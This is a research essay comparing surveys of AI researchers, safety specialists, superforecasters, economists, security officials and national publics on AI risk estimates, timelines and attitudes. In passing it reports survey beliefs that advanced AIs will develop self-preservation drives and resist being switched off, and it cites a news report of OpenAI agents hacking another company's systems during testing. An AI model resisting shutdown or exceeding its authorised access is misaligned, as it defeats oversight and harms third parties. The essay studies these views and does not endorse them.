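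Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than everyone else. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. The difference is probably smaller than these medians suggest, because most people answer such questions in round numbers and nearly half of all respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly more than half of one group did so, its median would jump from 5% to 10%. When respondents divided 100% among five possible outcomes, the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in every region.

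Interviews give a different impression of Asia. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with China's AI research community reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI leads to extremely rapid progress. One said of Chinese companies, "They just want to use AI to make some money." Several European researchers described similar scepticism at home and contrasted it with attitudes in Silicon Valley. The survey is better evidence, because these are only a few people's accounts of their colleagues. However, it covers all of Asia and records where people studied rather than where they work.

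Women in the AI Impacts survey generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad, but only about one respondent in ten was a woman. In the American public, by contrast, women are more negative than men. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias in AI systems as their main worry.

### Prior thought and belief in AGI

How much researchers have thought about AI risk seems to matter more than their seniority or employer. On the extinction questions, those who had thought about the issue "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think a lot about the subject *because* it worries them.

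Another comparison in the same paper suggests a much wider gap, but it conflicts with a figure elsewhere in the paper. In this comparison, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The first group's median would then have to be above 10%, yet the paper elsewhere reports a median of 5% for both groups on that question. The modest difference between 9% and 5% is therefore the safer figure.

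Researchers' main worries about AI also vary with their views on AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Researchers who didn't think AGI inevitable were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%).

The believers were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. The people who said this may not be the same ones who think it more dangerous. About 95% of believers named a worry other than extinction, so most of those who wanted speed can't have been the ones most worried about extinction. Someone who expects AGI may expect more from it than other people do, and conclude that the world should either hurry to get the benefits or prepare for the dangers.

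### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people to try to find out which beliefs underlie these disagreements, and 111 responded. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and a group of safety researchers, meaning AI researchers whose main work is reducing risks from AI. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the survey. Field was also a fellow there.

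Academics made up 66.3% of the sample, people in industry 16.3%, safety researchers 9.3% and others 8.1%. These percentages fit 86 people rather than 111, presumably because some respondents did not give their occupation. The results for safety researchers seem to come from only seven people, because each of their averages is a whole number divided by seven (1.57, for example, is 11/7). The same reasoning suggests that the industry results come from 14 people and the academic results from 55.

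Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
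| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
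| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Even with only seven safety researchers, the 1.70-point gap between them and academics on whether catastrophic risks are overstated is too wide to be chance. Answers had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the margin of error on the gap is 1.96 × 1.19 × √(1/7 + 1/55) ≈ 0.94. The gap between industry and academics is only 0.30 points, with a margin of about 0.70, so it could easily be chance. The calculation treats the seven as a random sample of safety researchers, which they are not, because they all came from a single fellowship.

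The groups differed much less about how advanced AI would behave than about when it would arrive and whether people could stop it. All three leaned towards expecting it to have drives for self-preservation. But safety researchers thought that existing methods could lead to AGI, and almost all agreed that people could not count on switching off a misbehaving system. An academic who thinks AGI is decades away could call the risks overstated without disagreeing with safety researchers about what AGI would do.

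People can also think the risks are overstated and still take them seriously. Among all participants, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of participants agreed with both statements.

Field describes two outlooks behind the answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, that the risks are overstated and that AGI should come soon. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want more caution. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted AGI built.

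The data show that these beliefs tend to go together, but not that researchers fall into two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many researchers probably hold some beliefs from each outlook.

### Knowledge of the arguments

Many of the experts didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. Only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. People who knew more about it were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

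The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the rest.

Part of that difference comes from the safety researchers, who learn these terms at work. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was too low. If all seven were among the 26, about four of the other 19 (21%) agreed. That would narrow the gap from 26 points to 20, which is just within the margin of error for such small groups.

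Field also tested whether reading about AI risk changes experts' minds, by randomly assigning each participant one of four texts:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, explains why AI may not do what people want
- an essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as a baseline

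Participants rated the nine statements again after the reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Very different texts had similar effects, though participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field interprets the lack of significant change as a sign that participants held firm worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

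### Safety specialists

Specialists in AI safety and existential risk give much higher estimates of the risk than other AI researchers. At a February 2026 summit for leaders in these fields, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean was 34%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The attendees' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

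The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The attendees' question covered all causes, not only AI, and they answered more than two years later. They also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The figures include only attendees who agreed to share their answers, and the organisers had mostly invited people who already thought these risks deserved special attention.

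Among the specialists too, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher estimates of risk, with a correlation of −0.25 between the expected year and the estimate. Attendees as a whole leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's), but almost entirely because of those who expected AGI later. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards putting in more. Support was much stronger for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Researchers who agree that the future is dangerous can therefore still disagree about which danger deserves the most attention.

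### Staff at AI companies

Surveys reveal very little about people who work at the leading AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, but only 9 of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked at a company building frontier AI. The AI Impacts and UCL surveys reached more people in industry, but their published results don't separate staff at these companies from engineers elsewhere.

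Most of what is known comes from news reporting. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources for Axios, who said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. In August, a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems during testing.

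These accounts are good evidence that serious concern exists inside the companies, but we can infer little from them about how common it is. Nobody knows what share of staff "many employees" represents, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, resign publicly or sign an open letter. The accounts still carry some weight because the employees are speaking against their own financial interests. They are also about systems that the researchers surveyed in 2023 and 2024 had never seen.

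### Learning, self-selection and money

Learning the arguments about AI risk may make people more worried, but it seems to explain only a small part of the gap between safety specialists and other AI researchers. The median estimate was 9% among AI researchers who had thought a lot about the issue, compared with 5% for the typical researcher and 25% for the specialists, so extra thought accounts for about 4 of the 20 points. The comparison is rough, because the questions and dates differ and a person can think about a subject for years without reading the best arguments about it.

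Self-selection could produce a large gap without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 800 put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 200 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into safety work, 8 safety researchers will come from the first group and 40 from the second. Their median estimate will be 30%, while the median across all 1,000 researchers will still be 5%. Field's safety researchers and the summit's attendees were probably even more strongly self-selected, because they had also joined a fellowship or accepted an invitation.

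Money could influence both sides. A researcher at an AI company profits if AI spreads quickly, while a safety researcher's job depends on funders who believe the risks are serious. The equal medians in industry and academia suggest that working for a company doesn't lower people's estimates much. But the medians could also be equal because opposite effects cancel out, for example if companies attract optimists and then show them alarming results.

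Money may affect what researchers do more than what they believe. Marks said that companies keep building AI they consider dangerous because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If so, a worried employee can keep working without deciding that the risk is small.

Self-selection seems the most likely main cause of the gap, mostly because the samples of specialists are very selective and the measured effects of learning and employment are very small. None of these surveys tests this explanation directly.

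### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that people who produce knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain about it, because they see its failures and the judgement calls behind its successes. People one step away, such as managers and committed users, hear mainly about the successes and are more confident. Outsiders and opponents are also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology dips in the middle.

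Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who build the most advanced systems will have more doubts than people who sell or enthusiastically use them. The reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI fit this, as does the milder view of AI among heavy users in the Annenberg surveys. However, concern isn't the same as uncertainty, since a worried person may be very certain of disaster.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. Their evidence is mainly that researchers have many different worries and hopes, but a group can hold diverse opinions even if each member is sure of their own. A better test would compare people who work more and less closely with AI. The UCL team could do this roughly, because 75% of its respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI and 20% said "somewhat", but the published analysis doesn't compare the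 two groups' answers.

Direct measures of confidence are rare. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about when AI might have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Median confidence in their own forecasts was 51% for the researchers and 52% for the public. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that both insiders and outsiders will be unsure. However, the survey had no separate group of committed users, so it can't show whether they are more confident than the other two groups.

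AI Impacts asked half of its respondents by what year machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each milestone. The number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates measures how uncertain that person is. Comparing these ranges between people who build AI systems and people who mainly apply them would test MacKenzie's idea much better than counting their worries.

### Following researchers over time

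Learning, self-selection and money would each produce a different pattern of answers. To tell them apart, a research team would need to question students before they choose a speciality and then follow them into their jobs. The team would ask for the same probability estimates each year, test participants' knowledge of the arguments instead of relying on self-ratings, and record who pays each participant.

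| Explanation | Before choosing a job | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Future safety researchers give much the same estimates as their classmates | Estimates rise once people learn the arguments, including among those who never work on safety |
| Self-selection | Future safety researchers already give higher estimates | The gap changes little |
| Pay or funding | Estimates don't predict who pays people later | Estimates fall after people join AI companies and rise after they take safety jobs |

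Advances in AI would also change everyone's estimates, so the team would have to compare people who changed jobs with similar people who didn't. If one student in fifty went into safety work, the team would need to recruit 5,000 students to follow 100 future safety researchers. Participants who joined leading AI companies would be among the most informative and perhaps the hardest to keep in the study, since O'Donovan and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to make AI researchers' views harder to find out.

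## Forecasters, economists, executives and officials

Many people who advise on AI or govern it have never built AI systems, and some of them expect a very different future than AI researchers do. The best-known disagreement is between AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting contest.

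### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The organisers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median estimate for the period to 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general. A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar gives medians for earlier dates and for a lesser catastrophe.

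| Median forecast in 2022 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered, and everyone's forecasts predate ChatGPT, so these figures are a record of opinion in 2022.

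Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and gave prizes for good explanations.

Those who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Their opponents replied that AI might need to succeed only once, and that it could use engineered diseases or attacks on supply chains. The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems to AI, as some thought this would look too risky and others thought the efficiency gains would be too tempting.

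Few participants changed their minds over the four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The format is another possible explanation. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained that written feedback came slowly and that reading other people's hasty notes was hard work.

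About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap may therefore come from who took part and who stayed, as with the safety specialists who chose their field because they were already worried.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive don't account for the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the medians fell from about nine to six, but the difference grew from about 2 percentage points to 5.

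### Base rates and the choice of precedent

A common explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates is that they rely on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The best evidence for this comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up in April and May 2023 in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's moved from 25% to 20%. Even that small shift was not all due to argument, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun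 to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. Both groups also saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

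Both sides were therefore reasoning from precedent but disagreed about which precedent fits AI. The skeptics' reliance on base rates doesn't explain why they chose the slow history of human societies over the fate of large mammals.

The gap narrowed when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being. The skeptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, but not until 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045.

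The skeptics were still concerned about AI risk despite their low estimates. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes.

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters did worst relative to experts on AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average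 chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule is close to the skeptics' starting assumption. It worked for most subjects, including green technology, where forecasters expected too much progress, but it failed for AI.

Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the data don't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts can't have a track record on AGI, so nobody can check whether their probabilities for it are reliable.

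### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the survey. The figures below come from two rounds in spring 2026, which the institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

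| April–June 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the U.S. over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

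Superforecasters were the most likely to expect a serious accident or attack, but they were also the most optimistic overall. The public considered such an event half as likely as superforecasters did, but was the least optimistic. This may be partly because the public expects AI to progress more slowly, and so to bring fewer benefits and harms.

The first row also limits what base rates can explain. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, both of which have many precedents. If relying on precedent lowers superforecasters' estimates, it seems to do so mainly for unprecedented disasters.

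Experts' estimates of a much larger catastrophe depended on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for a catastrophe of the same size without assuming rapid progress, so these results don't suggest that experts have become more alarmed, though the panel's experts are a broader group. The institute's summary of the 2026 results gives these estimates only for experts, so it is unclear whether superforecasters' estimates are still far lower.

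Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rating of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale, rose by 0.39, compared with 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. The most common view among superforecasters went from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century", like electricity. This fits a study by Rosenberg and colleagues in which skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

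On some questions, panellists predict what other panellists will conclude, and people can easily mistake their answers for direct forecasts. For instance, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct how it presented one such question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Economists

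The best recent survey of economists covers growth and jobs but not extinction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Only 3% of invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, although it paid them $100 an hour. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers because younger and European economists were more likely to take part.

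Economists expected AI to improve. On average, they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, compared with 55% among superforecasters. They differed from people working on AI in how much they thought rapid progress would change the economy.

| Median forecast of annual U.S. growth, 2045–2049 | Economists | AI industry and policy | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
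| If AI progress is rapid by 2030 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13. But economists disagreed a good deal among themselves, and Karger and colleagues found larger differences within the groups than between them.

Economists' explanations of their overall forecasts directly support the claim that they judge AI by past automation. They cited historical base rates, slow adoption and the economic effects of earlier general-purpose technologies. Superforecasters arrived at the same 2.5%, so this way of thinking isn't unique to economists. Economists still saw a risk to jobs, expecting the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if progress is rapid.

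Economists differed most sharply from the public on policy. While 72% of them supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee, whereas the public favoured all three.

### National security professionals

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant survey of military and security officials. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts from April to July 2026. Respondents ranged from former Under Secretaries to retired flag officers, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

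The sample is not representative of the profession. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey, and 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy.

In a survey reported by the Institute for Security and Technology, 33% of respondents thought that people would permanently lose control of AI within ten years, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. In 2023, 58% of AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These results can't show which group is more worried, because the researchers were asked about a far worse outcome but were given no deadline.

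The think tank emphasises another figure, that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. These respondents did not necessarily think the risk was high. Someone who would accept no risk and estimates it at 0.1% counts towards the 61%, as does someone who gives 1% for both.

Their main worry, misuse of AI by adversaries, reflects their work. It was the most common choice of threat to American security, with 72% placing it in their top three. They saw the greatest military risk as AI speeding up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow. Half found the use of AI in nuclear command systems concerning, and 21% viewed it positively. AI researchers also named misuse more often than loss of control in the University College London survey, so a security career may have more effect on the kind of misuse people picture than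 on whether they worry about misuse.

### Executives, legislators and civil servants

None of these surveys sampled company executives, serving legislators or civil servants as separate groups, so this comparison leaves them out. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 survey of corporate leaders on similar questions, but business opinion from that year is a poor guide to opinion in late 2026. In the security survey, 17% of respondents had experience in Congress, a category that combines members, staff and support agencies.

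The claim that executives play down AI's dangers because they have money at stake therefore remains untested. Some prominent executives have instead emphasized the danger to jobs. Karger and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median respondent in every group they surveyed expected only small declines in the share of people in the workforce by 2030, in line with an ageing population. A few public warnings can't show what executives in general believe, and warning that AI will replace workers also advertises its capabilities.

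There is also little evidence that officials' views follow those of voters. The security professionals answered in confidence, and many had already left government, so they had little reason to say what voters wanted to hear.

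## Differences between countries

Most of the polls described so far are American, and Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries its usual question about AI in daily life. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 50% of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. Australia (49%) and Canada (45%) were also near the top, while Japan and Indonesia were also below the median of 34%.

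The gap between English-speaking and Asian countries could reflect differences in people's contact with AI, in what they stand to gain from it, or in their values. It could also come partly from differences in how pollsters recruit respondents and how people answer survey questions.

### Who takes part

Pew's survey is the best cross-national one for comparing whole populations, though it leaves out China. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom, and in person in ten, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria. It used probability panels in the United States and Australia.

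The broadest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, which helped fund it. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, answered questions online. The share willing to trust AI systems ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland.

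The samples matched most national populations on age, gender and region, but not on education in poorer countries. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, as did 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China, compared with 56% in the United States. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than their national populations.

In the Melbourne survey, 92% of Indian respondents used AI at least every few months. But when Pew interviewed Indians in person in early 2025, fewer than half had heard even a little about AI.

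Gillespie and colleagues found the same differences between countries after controlling for age and education. This check is useful but limited, because fewer than 150 of their Indian respondents had no degree. Those respondents had all joined an online panel, so they can't represent Indians who have never heard of AI.

The polling company Ipsos also surveys people online. Its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average across 30 countries, 52% of people were excited about products and services that use AI and 53% were nervous about them. Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia were among the most excited. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, also places Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic. Part of its evidence is that more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore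 expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, but people who expect a profound change may not expect it to be good.

Online samples probably exaggerate enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries. In the Melbourne survey, 74% of people in emerging economies and 51% in advanced ones were at least moderately excited about AI. In Pew's survey, the average share who were more excited than concerned was 16% in both groups of countries. The questions differed, and Pew didn't survey some very enthusiastic countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points in one survey and none in the other.

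### How people answer

The gap between Asian and English-speaking countries does appear in Pew's better samples. The last column below excludes respondents who chose the middle answer or didn't answer.

| Pew, 2025 | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Concerned, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% | 79% |
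| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% | 83% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 75% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 64% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 54% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 42% |

On average, concern was 22 points lower in the four Asian countries, but excitement was only 6 points higher. The other 16 points are people who chose the middle answer or didn't answer. If people in South Korea and Japan tend to avoid strong answers on any subject, they could appear less concerned than they are.

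But that habit doesn't seem to explain the gap. Among people who took a side, an average of 80% in the English-speaking countries and 57% in the Asian ones were more concerned, which is still a 23-point difference. The interview method doesn't explain it either, since Pew phoned people in both South Korea and Canada.

A different picture emerges when people rate their worry and their hopes separately, as they did in the Melbourne survey.

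| Melbourne survey, late 2024 | Use AI at least every few months | Worry (1–5) | Expected benefits (1–5) | Perceived risks (1–5) | Current laws are adequate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 92% | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| China | 89% | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Singapore | 73% | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| South Korea | 61% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Japan | 50% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
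| United States | 53% | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Canada | 50% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Australia | 50% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

South Koreans and Americans were equally worried, although they are at opposite ends of Pew's ranking. Indians saw as much risk as Americans did but expected far more benefit. Apart from China, these countries differ much more in the benefits people expect than in how much they worry. Heavy users, graduates and AI researchers also differ from other people mainly in the benefits they expect. Pew's question asks people to weigh their worries against their hopes, so a country where people have ordinary worries and high hopes will look unconcerned.

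Japan can rank among the calmest or the most worried countries, depending on the survey question. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of Japanese respondents were at least moderately worried, only 37% were excited, and their hopes were as low as Americans'. In Pew's survey, however, only 28% of Japanese respondents chose "more concerned than excited", and most picked the middle answer.

Part of the gap could also arise because people in some countries are more likely to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, perhaps from politeness. In the Melbourne survey, 82% of people in emerging economies were at least moderately optimistic and 56% were worried, compared with 61% and 64% in advanced economies. If this tendency added 10 points to every answer in emerging economies, the true gap would be 11 points instead of 21 for optimism, and 18 instead of 8 for worry. The tendency can't explain the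 whole pattern, because it would raise worry as well as optimism.

Translation is harder to check. The Melbourne team had one translator put the questions into each language and another put them back into English. This catches mistakes, but a translated word can pass the check and still be stronger or weaker than the original. English has "concerned", "worried", "nervous" and "afraid", and another language may divide the same range differently. If a translator chose a word closer to "afraid", fewer people would say it described them, even if they felt the same as people in other countries. Translation is unlikely to explain differences between countries that share a language, such as the 11-point gap between the United States and the United Kingdom.

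### Extinction, China and India

These results don't show which countries most fear that AI will end humanity. Pew's question doesn't mention any specific harm. Gillespie and colleagues asked about many risks, including cyberattacks, misinformation, job loss and environmental damage, but didn't ask about extinction or loss of human control.

Almost all good survey data on extinction risk from AI come from the United States. A 2023 German survey asked about AI becoming uncontrollable, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included British participants, but neither provides a national figure comparable with the American polls. Questions about general concern over AI can't substitute for questions about extinction, since older and younger Americans ranked in opposite orders on the two in 2023. Broader research on attitudes to AI also covers countries unevenly. In the review by Biały and colleagues,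 28.3% of the studies covered the United States, 8.4% China and 5.6% India, though China and India together have about a third of the world's people.

Most evidence on Chinese opinion comes from educated people in cities who answer online surveys. In the Melbourne survey, more than 80% of Chinese respondents were optimistic and excited about AI, and 43% were worried. Average worry rose in most of the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, but in China it fell from 2.6 to 2.4. The Chinese sample was disproportionately urban, and people over 65 made up 10% of it but 17% of the population, so national opinion may differ. People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, even in an anonymous survey.

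Data on India are better because Pew interviewed people in person, but they mainly show that many Indians had no opinion yet. About a quarter gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement, and only 14% had heard a lot about AI. Even so, 89% trusted India to regulate AI effectively, and 71% had a lot of trust. Many of these people can't have known much about AI or the rules for it, so they were probably expressing confidence in the country or its government.

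### Age and education abroad

Poushter and colleagues found that in 2025, older people were more concerned about AI than younger people in the United States and 18 other countries. The age gap was usually much wider in the other countries than in the United States.

| More concerned than excited, 2025 | Ages 18–34 | Ages 50 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 18% | 59% | 41 |
| Brazil | 32% | 60% | 28 |
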